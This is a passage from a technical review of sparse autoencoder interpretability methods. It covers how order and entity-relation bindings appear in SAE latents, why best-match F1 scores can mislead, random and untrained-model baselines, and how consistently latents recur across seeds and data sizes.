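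The latent does not account for the whole mechanism. It was inactive for about 36% of outputs, and about 14% of all outputs kept their order even though it was active. Other latents may represent the order in those cases, or scaling may have changed the activation too little to reverse the stronger preferences. The swaps also do not show that the model normally depends on this latent.

All these figures come from one SAE on one toy model. Since an SAE's settings can determine which latents it learns, a test on several SAEs trained with different random seeds would show whether this latent is typical. *Order by Scale* leaves the search for similar codes in large language models to future work. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that some latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B fire together in clusters that map out subspaces. Relative strengths could carry information within such a cluster, but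 the finding doesn't show that either model uses them to store order.

### Four explanations for shared top latents

Suppose an SAE has the same top latents on $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$. The model may have discarded the order, or the order may be in the strengths of those latents, in weaker latents outside the top $k$, or in the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Let $S$ be the set of shared top latents, $z_i$ the activations and $e$ the reconstruction error for $(a, b)$, with primes for $(b, a)$. The difference between the model's two vectors then splits exactly into three parts:

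$$x - x' = \sum_{i \in S} (z_i - z_i')\, d_i \; + \sum_{i \notin S} (z_i - z_i')\, d_i \; + \; (e - e')$$

If the model discards the order, the whole difference is zero, as in the perfectly symmetric addition model. Otherwise, at least one of the three parts is nonzero.

The same pair of vectors can lead to any of the other three outcomes, depending on the SAE. A reader's comment on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post about the experiments with shapes and colours, points out that the sum and the difference of two directions span the same plane as the directions themselves. The vector for $(a, b)$ is therefore also

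$$0.7\,v_a + 0.3\,v_b = 0.5\,(v_a + v_b) + 0.2\,(v_a - v_b)$$

An SAE could learn a latent along $v_a + v_b$, which fires at 0.71 in both orders, and two more along $v_a - v_b$ and $v_b - v_a$, each of which fires at 0.28 in only one order. If it learned only the first latent, all the information about order would be in the reconstruction error. That SAE would still reconstruct 86% of the vector's squared length, so an SAE can have a fairly good reconstruction score even if its latents don't distinguish the two orders.

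| Where the order is | Activations on $(a, b)$ | Activations on $(b, a)$ | What a classifier needs to name the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | $a$: 0.5, $b$: 0.5 | $a$: 0.5, $b$: 0.5 | Fails even on the model's full vector |
| Strengths of the shared latents | $a$: 0.7, $b$: 0.3 | $a$: 0.3, $b$: 0.7 | Activation values of the shared latents; on/off states are not enough |
| Weaker latents | Sum: 0.71, $a - b$: 0.28 | Sum: 0.71, $b - a$: 0.28 | Latents outside the shared top set |
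| Reconstruction error | Sum: 0.71 | Sum: 0.71 | The error vector; no latent helps |

The last column describes the measurement for each case. A researcher trains a linear classifier to identify the first token from the full vector, the shared latents' values, the remaining latents or the error, then tests it on new inputs. If that input shows which two tokens are present but not their order, the classifier should be right half the time, so 50% is the chance level.

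Under the magnitude code, a linear probe can identify the first token because it only has to pick the token with the largest strength. But if the tokens are numbered and there are three or more, no linear probe can tell whether the lower-numbered token comes first. With tokens 1, 2 and 3, the answer is yes for (1, 2) and no for (3, 2), so the probe must give token 1 a higher weight than token 3. The answer is also yes for (2, 3) and no for (2, 1), which requires the opposite. A researcher who used this second probe could wrongly conclude that the model had discarded the order.

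The order may be encoded in more than one of the vector's three parts, and a classifier can't show which of them the model uses. To test this with an intervention, the researcher replaces one part of the vector for $(a, b)$ with the same part from $(b, a)$, leaves the other two unchanged, and checks whether the model reverses its output. Replacing all three parts replaces the entire vector, so it must reverse the output in the copying model, where the pair has no other route to the output. If no single replacement reverses the output, the order may be spread over several parts, and the researcher can replace two at a time.

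Running the model on the SAE's reconstruction alone is a quicker way to check whether the reconstruction error matters. If the model still outputs every pair in the right order, the error isn't necessary for this task. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that a fact-retrieval model keeps its full accuracy when run on SAE reconstructions, even though the SAE's latents don't show the relevant variable cleanly.

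In an ordinary transformer, "discarded" can only mean that the order is missing from the vector under study. The model may still encode the order at another token position, where a later attention layer can read it.

Errors in the activation values can also hide an order encoded in the strengths. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes a systematic gap between SAEs, which compute all activations with one fixed encoder, and older methods that search for the best activations separately for each input. Suppose the directions for $a$ and $b$ are 60 degrees apart, and the encoder takes dot products with them. For $0.7\,v_a + 0.3\,v_b$, it returns 0.85 and 0.65, so the difference between the two strengths shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. The researcher can correct this by keeping the same active latents and choosing the activations that best reconstruct the vector, which recovers 0.7 and 0.3.

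## Facts about entities: a variable the model uses that no single latent shows

A model that reads "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in London" must keep track of which city goes with which person to answer where Alice lives. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* traced how a small transformer trained on artificial facts does this, then trained SAEs on the vectors involved. *Investigating Relational Composition*, by one of the study's co-authors, gives more detail. The model depends on a combination of entity and relation, such as "Alice" and "lives in", but no single latent identifies that combination well.

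### How the model looks up a fact

The transformer has two layers with two attention heads each, a 256-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, and each fact consists of an entity, a relation, a value and a comma. The prompt ends with a question consisting of a relation, an entity and a question mark, and the model must output the matching value. The relation comes before the entity in the question, so the model can't match the two tokens in order and copy the token that followed. After training on 16 million prompts, the model answered every test prompt correctly.

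The circuit works in three steps.

1. At the comma after each fact, one first-layer head writes an address, a vector that combines the entity and the relation. The other head writes the payload, which is the value.
2. At the question mark, the address head collects the entity and relation in the question.
3. The second layer compares the question with the address at each comma, attends to the comma that matches, and copies its payload to the output.

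Linear probes support this division between the two heads. At the commas, they decoded the entity, the relation and the pair from the address head with 100% accuracy. They decoded the value with 100% accuracy from the payload head and 0.0% from the address head. Before the first layer, they decoded the value with 1.13% accuracy, about what guessing among 100 values would give.

#### An address made by addition

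The experimenters averaged the address head's output for each of the 1,000 pairs of entity and relation and fitted the formula

$$\text{address}(E, R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same for all pairs, $u_E$ depends only on the entity, and $v_R$ depends only on the relation. The formula explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.9996, but this is weaker evidence because both contain $\mu$, which raises the similarity.

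*Investigating Relational Composition* does not state how many entities and relations make up the 1,000 pairs. The calculations below, which are not in either account of the study, assume 100 entities and ten relations, with all pairs equally common. Under these assumptions, the formula would explain only about 11% of the variance among 1,000 unrelated random vectors, so the close fit is not due to the number of adjustable terms.

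The architecture explains much of the address's additive structure. A first-layer head outputs a weighted average of vectors copied from single tokens, so the address is exactly additive if the attention weights are the same for every entity-relation pair. The head could hardly have produced a separate, arbitrary vector for each pair. It had to learn in training to attend to the entity and relation of the right fact and to ignore the value.

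#### Matching and moving addresses

An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier one. The larger their dot product, the more attention the earlier token receives. In both second-layer heads, the query at the question mark had its largest dot product with the key at the correct comma in every test prompt, by an average margin of about 103 over the strongest wrong comma. If each head has 128 dimensions and uses the standard scaling, this margin gives the correct comma about 9,000 times as much attention as the strongest wrong one. When one head's query was paired with the other head's keys, which the model never does, the correct comma had the largest dot product about as often as expected by chance.

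To test whether the address controls the answer, the experimenters copied the correct fact's address onto the comma of another fact in the prompt. Two commas now matched the question, and the model's prediction was split between their values. When the experimenters also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's value. The difference between the two values' logits went from −24.46 to +24.49. Random damage would be very unlikely to produce such a reversal.

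The experiment moves the whole address, so it doesn't test the entity and relation separately. Matching on the entity alone would be enough in any prompt where only one fact is about the entity in the question. If the facts were drawn at random, about 4–7% of prompts contain another fact about that entity. The model answered those correctly too, so under that assumption it must also use the relation. Replacing only $u_E$ or only $v_R$ in an address would test this directly.

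### What the SAEs found

The experimenters trained BatchTopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, of which eight were active on average, on two sets of activations at the commas: the address head's output and the residual stream after the first layer, which also contains the payload. The SAEs explained about 99.9% of the variance in the head's output and about 99.7% in the residual stream. The experimenters scored the best matches by F1.

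| Activations | Variable | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Address head | Entity | 0.585 |
| Address head | Relation | 0.778 |
| Residual stream | Value | 0.958 |
| Residual stream | Entity and relation together | 0.195 |

A linear probe identifies the pair in the same residual stream with 100% accuracy, so a best F1 of 0.195 looks like a serious failure. *Investigating Relational Composition* relates this result to what Wattenberg and Viégas call dark matter, information in a network that standard methods have difficulty finding, but does not call it a full example. The model keeps its full accuracy when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions, so they still contain the address. The latents must therefore carry the address in some form that the best F1 does not detect.

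### Why a perfect entity latent would score 0.18

Suppose the SAE has learned one flawless latent for each entity and one for each relation. The latent for Alice fires on every fact about Alice. As a detector of "Alice, lives in", it has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/10, because nine in ten of its firings are for other relations:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

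The latent for "lives in" does worse, at 0.02, because it also fires for 99 other people. The best F1 for every pair would therefore be 0.18, close to the reported 0.195, even though checking which two latents are on would identify the pair without error. But the score for a perfect split depends on the assumed numbers. It would be 0.10 with 50 entities and 20 relations, and 0.33 with 200 entities and five relations.

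Wattenberg and Viégas, whose theory motivated the study, also predict separate latents for the parts of an additive code. They associate dark matter with other schemes, such as outer products and ID vectors. An ID vector marks two tokens as belonging together without describing either.

Low scores like these are a general problem with matching one latent to one variable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of a bird's "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". An SAE might represent all three with a shared latent for yellow plus a latent for each body part, and a search for the single best latent cannot recover that combination. Karvonen and colleagues' board reconstruction score would also miss the combination in the Alice example, because the Alice latent's precision for "Alice, lives in" is 0.1, far below the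 score's cut-off.

#### Does the model represent the pair at all?

The second layer can find the right fact without a direction for each entity-relation pair. Suppose a matching entity adds 1 to the dot product and a matching relation adds another 1. For the question "Where does Alice live?", the comma after "Alice lives in Paris" scores 2, while the commas after "Alice works in Rome" and "Bob lives in London" score 1 each. The head attends to the comma with the highest total, so it combines entity and relation only when it compares the commas.

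The 100% accuracy of the pair probe doesn't contradict this. A probe can choose among the 1,000 pairs by adding an entity score and a relation score for each one. If the scores come from probes that identify the entity and the relation perfectly, the correct pair has the highest total. The experiments show that the model uses an address from which the pair can be read, but not that it has a feature for each pair. If it has no such features, an SAE without pair latents describes it correctly.

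### Where the SAE does fall short

A perfect split would give entity and relation scores of 1.00. At the address head, where no payload interferes and the probes are perfect, the entity score was only 0.585 and the relation score 0.778. These scores show that the latents there don't cleanly detect the entity and the relation, and they are better evidence of this shortfall than the low score for pairs.

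The number of active latents may be partly responsible. Two latents are enough to describe an address, but the SAE uses eight on average. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that SAEs mix features when too many latents are active as well as when too few are. Allowing more active latents also made recovery worse in Bal's first training runs. Training the SAE on the address head with $k = 2$ would be a simple test.

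The scores for the parts and the score for the pair come from different activations, so they can't be combined into a single description of the dictionary. The table shows what to expect if all the scores came from the same activations. In the last row, the latents' precision and recall both equal the F1 measured at the address head, and their errors are random.

| Dictionary | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | Pair F1, best single latent | Pair F1, entity and relation latents both on |
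|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect latents for entities and relations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Perfect latents for pairs only | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.00 | No such latents |
| Entity and relation latents as imperfect as the head's | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

A score of 0.195 for pairs doesn't establish the first of these. If a tenth of the pairs had perfect latents of their own, and the best matches for the rest were entity latents like those in the last row, the average would be 0.196. The dictionary would then contain two incomplete codes, one for pairs and one for entities.

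#### Measurements that would decide

The most useful missing numbers are the entity and relation scores in the residual stream. They would show whether the SAE had split the address into its parts, with high scores meaning that it had. *Investigating Relational Composition* describes the SAE as recovering the address much less compactly in the residual stream than at the head, which suggests that the entity and relation scores are lower there. If so, a clean split is unlikely, and some latents probably respond to particular pairs or small groups of pairs.

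A second measurement would use two latents. The researcher would take the best latent for Alice and the best for "lives in", predict the pair only when both are on, and calculate the F1 on new prompts. The researcher would choose the two latents separately because a dictionary of 1,024 latents contains 523,776 possible pairs of latents, and a search through all of them would find some that fit one sample by luck.

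The additive formula also gives a reference direction for each part, which real models usually lack. A researcher can compare the decoder directions at the address head with $u_E$ and $v_R$, much as in the experiments with planted features. The comparison is approximate because the fit measures each part relative to the average. If the model's ten relation vectors are perpendicular and equally long, each has a cosine of 0.95 with its fitted $v_R$. For 100 entity vectors under the same conditions, the cosine with the fitted $u_E$ is above 0.99.

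A researcher could also compare whole sets of active latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests whether the latents active on an input with two features are the union of those active on each feature alone. In toy models with planted features, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to matching this union. In the fact model, an entity never appears without a relation, so its latents can't be recorded alone. A researcher could instead take the latents common to all facts about Alice and those common to all "lives in" facts, then check whether together they predict the set for "Alice, lives in".

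In language models, the same test gave much worse results. Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to 200 nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and counted how many of the noun's original latents switched off. The set of active latents changed substantially more than the meaning did. They also point out that a TopK SAE cannot pass this test in general, because it can activate new latents only by dropping others. That objection applies less to the fact model, where every comma follows exactly one entity, one relation and one value.

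### Addresses in language models

Large language models seem to use similar addresses. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes retrieval as matching a later pointer token to an earlier address token and then reading out the payload. In one experiment, the researchers replaced only the attention patterns of selected heads. One group of heads mainly determined which address the model read from and did not carry the object stored there.

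Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied short texts with several facts about each entity. They numbered the entities and relations in order of appearance and predicted both numbers from the activation at each value, such as "Australia" in a sentence about where a table was made. In a middle layer of Llama3-8B, two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. Along the two most important directions, the activations formed a grid, with entity number on one axis and relation number on the other.

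When a value's activation was moved across this grid, the model favoured the value most strongly in the cell for its own entity and relation, and less strongly farther from that cell. Disturbing the activations within the grid's plane lowered accuracy sharply, whereas disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. The model therefore relies on this plane, which stores the entity and relation as two coordinates.

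The best F1 could miss this code even if an SAE captured it. The first and third entities lie at different distances along the same direction, so a single latent might represent the entity number by how strongly it fires. Such a latent would be active on most facts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) finds that some latents that fire very often in language models are tied to binding in context. If the five entities are equally common and any activation counts as on, a latent that fires on every fact has an F1 of only 0.33 for each entity. Its correlation with the entity number would still reveal the match.

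## Untrained models and random dictionaries: how high scores go by chance

The best match's score may be partly luck, because it is the highest found in a search through thousands of latents. A null baseline measures how much is luck by repeating the search with something randomized, such as the labels, the transformer's weights or the SAE's directions.

### The best of thousands

Suppose a variable has nothing to do with any latent. On a sample of $n$ independent inputs, a latent's correlation with it will still not be exactly zero, but will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of $m$ such correlations, ignoring the sign, is roughly

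$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m)}{n}}$$

For 4,096 latents, the formula gives 0.13 with 1,000 inputs and 0.42 with 100. These values are slightly high, since a typical search would find about 0.12 and 0.37. With 1,000 inputs, about one search in twelve would exceed 0.13. The number of inputs matters much more than the size of the dictionary, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the size. A search that covers all 192 square states in Othello compares 786,432 pairs of latents and variables, yet the best correlation on 1,000 inputs rises only to about 0.17.

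The formula assumes that the inputs are independent and that neither the latents nor the variable are rare. The latents need not be independent of one another, because duplicate latents only lower the maximum. Rarity is a more serious problem. Suppose the variable is true on five of 1,000 inputs, and each of 4,096 latents fires on five inputs chosen at random. The chance that some latent shares two inputs with the variable is slightly better than even, and such a latent has a correlation of 0.40 with the variable, three times the formula's value.

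Small tasks also have few distinct inputs. A transformer computes the same vector every time it reads the same input, so running 100 distinct inputs ten times each gives 1,000 rows of data but exactly the same correlations as 100 rows, and the best chance match is still about 0.42. The effective sample size, $n$, can be even smaller than the number of distinct inputs. Modular addition with modulus 113 has 12,769 input pairs, but for latents and variables that depend only on the first number, $n$ is 113 and the chance level is 0.40. Consecutive positions in a board game share most of their pieces, so 1,000 positions from 20 games also have a much smaller effective sample size than 1,000 independent positions.

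### Shuffled labels and new inputs

A shuffled-label test measures the chance level without these assumptions. The researcher keeps the latents' activations fixed, randomly reassigns the variable's values among the inputs, repeats the whole search and records the best score. If only chance were at work, the true score would beat the scores from all 999 shuffles 1 time in 1,000. Each repeat has to include every choice made in the original search, such as choosing the activation threshold, or the estimated chance level will be too low.

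The shuffle must also preserve the dependence between inputs, so repeats of the same input must still share a label. For board games, the researcher can give each game the board labels of another game, move by move, which keeps the trends that all games share. For example, Othello boards fill up as the game goes on, so a latent that fires late in every game correlates with "there is a disc on B2". It correlates about equally well with the labels from another game, so the baseline includes this effect.

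Once the choice of latent is fixed, a test on held-out inputs involves only that latent, and luck contributes a correlation of about 0.03 in either direction on 1,000 new inputs. A latent that reached 0.13 in the search by luck will probably fall below 0.06. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight evaluations for SAEs in language models, uses this method to measure absorption. It splits a model's vocabulary into 80% for training and 20% for testing, chooses the latents that best detect a word's first letter on the training words, and measures absorption on the test words.

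In a small task, the researcher has to split the data by distinct input rather than by row. If 100 inputs appear ten times each and the researcher splits the rows into two halves at random, nearly every input appears in both halves, so a chance match that scores 0.42 in one half will score about 0.42 in the other.

A latent can pass both tests without being evidence of anything the transformer learned. If it fires on the token "papers", its correlation with "the current token is 'papers'" is not due to chance and will hold on new text. But the token's identity is part of the input, so it is also present in the activations of a transformer with random weights.

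### SAEs on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
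| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

In the re-randomised versions, each random matrix has the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaces. This matters because weights usually change in size during training, and some SAE scores depend on that size. The re-randomised models were closer to the trained models than the step-0 models were.

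The main score was automated interpretability. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict whether marked tokens in other texts activate the latent, and the score is the AUROC of these predictions. For Pythia-6.9B, with 100 latents from each SAE, the curves of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The randomised versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control in explained variance and in the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions. Results were similar when the SAEs were trained on ten times as much data and when the dictionary size was changed.

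The gap in interpretability between trained and random models was wider in the smaller models. This is consistent with the results of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and with those for the board-game models, where random weights usually gave much lower scores. Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts in language are usually rare, which is an assumption behind SAEs, but that useful concepts in chess may not be rare.

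One measure did separate the versions. For each latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over the texts that activate it most. The entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the randomised models, it stayed low, because most latents fired on one token or a few, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

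#### Why random weights still give interpretable latents

A simple explanation is that nothing makes random layers cancel a token's embedding, so it stays in the residual stream. An SAE at layer 4 of an untrained model can therefore find a latent for "papers" from the embedding alone. The control fits this explanation, since the interpretability disappears when each token no longer has a consistent embedding.

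Heap and colleagues consider two possibilities, that random networks preserve sparse structure in their input or that they add to it. The case for preservation takes one line. If the input is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse values. For the other possibility, they passed artificial data through a random two-layer MLP and trained SAEs on the output. When the input was sparse, the output could be rebuilt from only slightly fewer active latents than when the input was Gaussian noise. A random MLP therefore seems to produce fairly sparse-looking output from almost anything. They leave open which mechanism matters more in untrained transformers.

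They recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised models and measuring more directly how abstract a latent is. They argue that high average scores are not evidence that SAEs find something in trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing.

Comparison with an untrained model is especially useful for task variables that depend on the current token. Menon and colleagues studied a small English grammar with 60 words, using a model whose residual stream has 128 dimensions. Sixty random vectors in that space are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe could pick out the ten adverbs perfectly from random embeddings. An SAE latent is less flexible than a probe, but a correlation of 0.999 with "adverb" should still be compared with an untrained baseline before it counts as evidence of learned grammar.

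### Scores that do separate trained from untrained

In an appendix to SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison with more scores. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of both the untrained and the trained Pythia-1B.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well one latent predicts a labelled concept, such as a text's topic or language | Trained model clearly higher |
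| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents for gender improves a classifier of professions that had learned to rely on gender | Trained model clearly higher |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written explanation predicts where a latent fires | Trained model slightly higher |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | Untrained model higher |

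Of these, sparse probing is most like searching for a task variable, because it scores a single latent against known labels. On the untrained model, the best latents did about as well as, or worse than, single coordinates of the residual stream. This is encouraging for small transformers, where researchers can use such scores for every variable.

A probe on the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the untrained one, so part of the gap comes from the model and not from how well the SAE divides the residual stream into latents. The untrained model's 84% also shows that word identity alone can give high accuracy in tasks like these. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the reversed score, because it measures a drop in accuracy and the untrained model's classifiers start from a lower level. The comparison covers one layer of one model.

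### Random directions in a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a trained transformer but prevents part of the SAE from learning. It begins with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them present in each input, and SAEs of exactly the right size and sparsity.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so recovery was possible with this data.

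When the features' frequencies varied widely, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This second result, which the abstract reports, is less surprising than it sounds, because an SAE can explain much of the variance without the rare features. With the frequencies used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and about a third of the features occur on fewer than one input in 10,000. The equal-frequency result is more damaging, because common features cannot make up for missing ones there.

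#### Three restricted SAEs

The second experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. Besides fully trained SAEs, it tested three restricted versions.

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when each latent fires.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
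- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

According to the abstract, such baselines nearly match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly exceed them on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In causal editing, the experimenters copy some latents' values from one name to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language.

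These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline figures come from two different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69, while the soft-frozen one scored 0.87 and 0.73. Taking the best of several baselines for each score introduces a small selection effect. In 30 comparisons across three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing. Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAE is therefore too strong, but the gaps are small for dictionaries that are supposed to consist of random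 directions.

#### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because its latents can turn towards features. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of 0.02. A latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can turn up to 37 degrees towards the feature, which raises its cosine with the feature to 0.6. It can therefore carry much of a feature without reaching it, even though the paper correctly calculates that a random feature has practically no chance of lying within any latent's allowed range. The stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with the feature, and under that limit the scores fell to 0.64 for sparse probing and 0.68 for causal editing.

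The version of the frozen decoder in the table also has an advantage, because its directions are drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. They therefore already tend towards the directions in which activations vary most.

The causal editing score can also be high when an edit does nothing. It averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit with no effect fails the first part, passes the second and scores about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a weak result. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 and the baselines 0.48–0.52. Hardly any of the edits there can have worked, so the close scores are weak evidence about the dictionaries.

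#### Chance in the labels and chance in the directions

The sparse probing result is harder to explain. The paper suggests that among tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance. But the kind of chance correlation that a shuffled-label test detects is too weak to produce this result. With 73,728 latents and the 4,000 training texts that SAEBench uses for each task, the strongest such correlation is about 0.08. For a balanced yes/no task, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 54% on the same texts and 50% on new ones, far below 69%.

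The correlations are real, even though the directions are placed at random. If texts about two topics have different average activations, the averages differ slightly along nearly every direction in the space, and a search through thousands of random directions will find one along which they differ more. The formula for the best correlation also gives the best cosine if $n$ is replaced by the number of dimensions. The closest of 73,728 random encoder directions has a cosine of about 0.10 with the direction that separates the topics, five times the typical value. Its correlation with the topic will hold on new texts, so testing on held-out inputs or shuffling the labels won't reveal that the SAE never learned it.

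High scores by chance are more likely in small transformers. In a residual stream of 512 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions has a cosine of about 0.19 with a given task variable's direction. With 1,024 random directions in 128 dimensions, the best cosine is about 0.34. The paper reports tests only on large language models, but its baselines take little compute to train and probably matter more for small transformers.

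### What follows for a single latent

These experiments mostly measure averages over many latents or tasks, and they show that a good average is not enough to validate a dictionary. A claim about one latent needs its own comparison, in which the researcher repeats the search for the same variable with each baseline.

| Baseline | What a clearly higher score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
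| Shuffled labels | Luck in the search | The latent follows the input's tokens or a correlated variable |
| SAE on an untrained transformer | A match that the input and architecture already provide | A large set of random directions in the trained model would match too |
| SAE with a frozen encoder or decoder | A match that random directions already provide | The latent follows a correlated variable, or the model does not use it |

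Suppose the best latent for a knight on f3 has an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.10 under shuffled labels, 0.15 in an untrained model and 0.80 with a frozen decoder. The transformer has learned something about the knight, but the latent's learned direction contributes little to the match. If the untrained model also reached 0.80, the score would be little evidence that the transformer had learned anything about the knight.

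A latent that fails to beat a baseline can still have a clear meaning. For example, the latent for "papers" in an untrained model is correctly described as a detector of that word, but a score that ties the baseline is not evidence of learning. A tie for most latents also does not count against a particular latent that beats its baseline by a wide margin. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* likewise presents its results as a criticism of the scores and not as a judgment on SAEs.

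### Training the SAE again

If a latent corresponds to something in the transformer, a second SAE trained on the same model should have it too. The usual test is whether the second SAE has a decoder direction whose cosine with the latent's is at least 0.7. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite Paulo and Belrose, who changed only the random seed and found that about 30% of latents recurred in SAEs for Llama-3-8B. In Delisle and Tan's own smaller SAEs, roughly half did.

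Chance matches are not a concern at this threshold. For GPT-2, with 3,072 latents in 768 dimensions, a latent's best match in a set of random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14. But two latents can pass the threshold and still have different meanings. If one SAE has a latent along $v_a$ and the other has one along $v_a + v_b$, with $v_a$ and $v_b$ perpendicular and equally long, their cosine is 0.71.

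The information a latent carries can also recur across runs even when the latent itself does not. According to Delisle and Tan, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents mostly span the same subspaces in every run, and that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. This can happen when the data do not determine which latents should span a plane, as with the shapes and colours of equal strength.

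#### More data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each SAE's latents one to one with the reference latents, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent has a consistent counterpart if both pairings select the same reference latent, and it counts as shared if both cosines also exceed 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B.

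| SAE | Activations | Consistent counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The smaller SAEs were already close to the reference in reconstruction and sparse probing. A researcher who checked only those scores would conclude that 25 million activations were enough, even though five out of six BatchTopK latents would differ from those that longer training produces.

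The high rate of consistent counterparts is weak evidence of shared meaning. In one example, a latent for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions was paired with one for mathematical formatting. In that example and one of two others, the paired latents have the same index number. Independently initialised dictionaries would hardly ever match like this, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that decoder directions stay close to their starting values early in training, when reconstruction is already good. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared start, and a different seed would probably give lower figures.

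It is also unclear how much the amount of data contributed to the differences. The study describes the number of training steps as fixed, but also says that each activation was used once. In batches of 2,048, 5 million activations allow about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference. If the smaller runs were that short, they were undertrained as well as short of data.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, smaller and larger samples lead to the same latents. The proof assumes that all the best solutions have the same directions, in any order. The shapes and colours violate this assumption, and more data would not fix that.

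### A few very large activations

Surprisingly, Delisle and Tan found that in seven of ten language models, the latents most important to the model recurred less reliably across seeds than others. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set the latent to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match under another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen ones.

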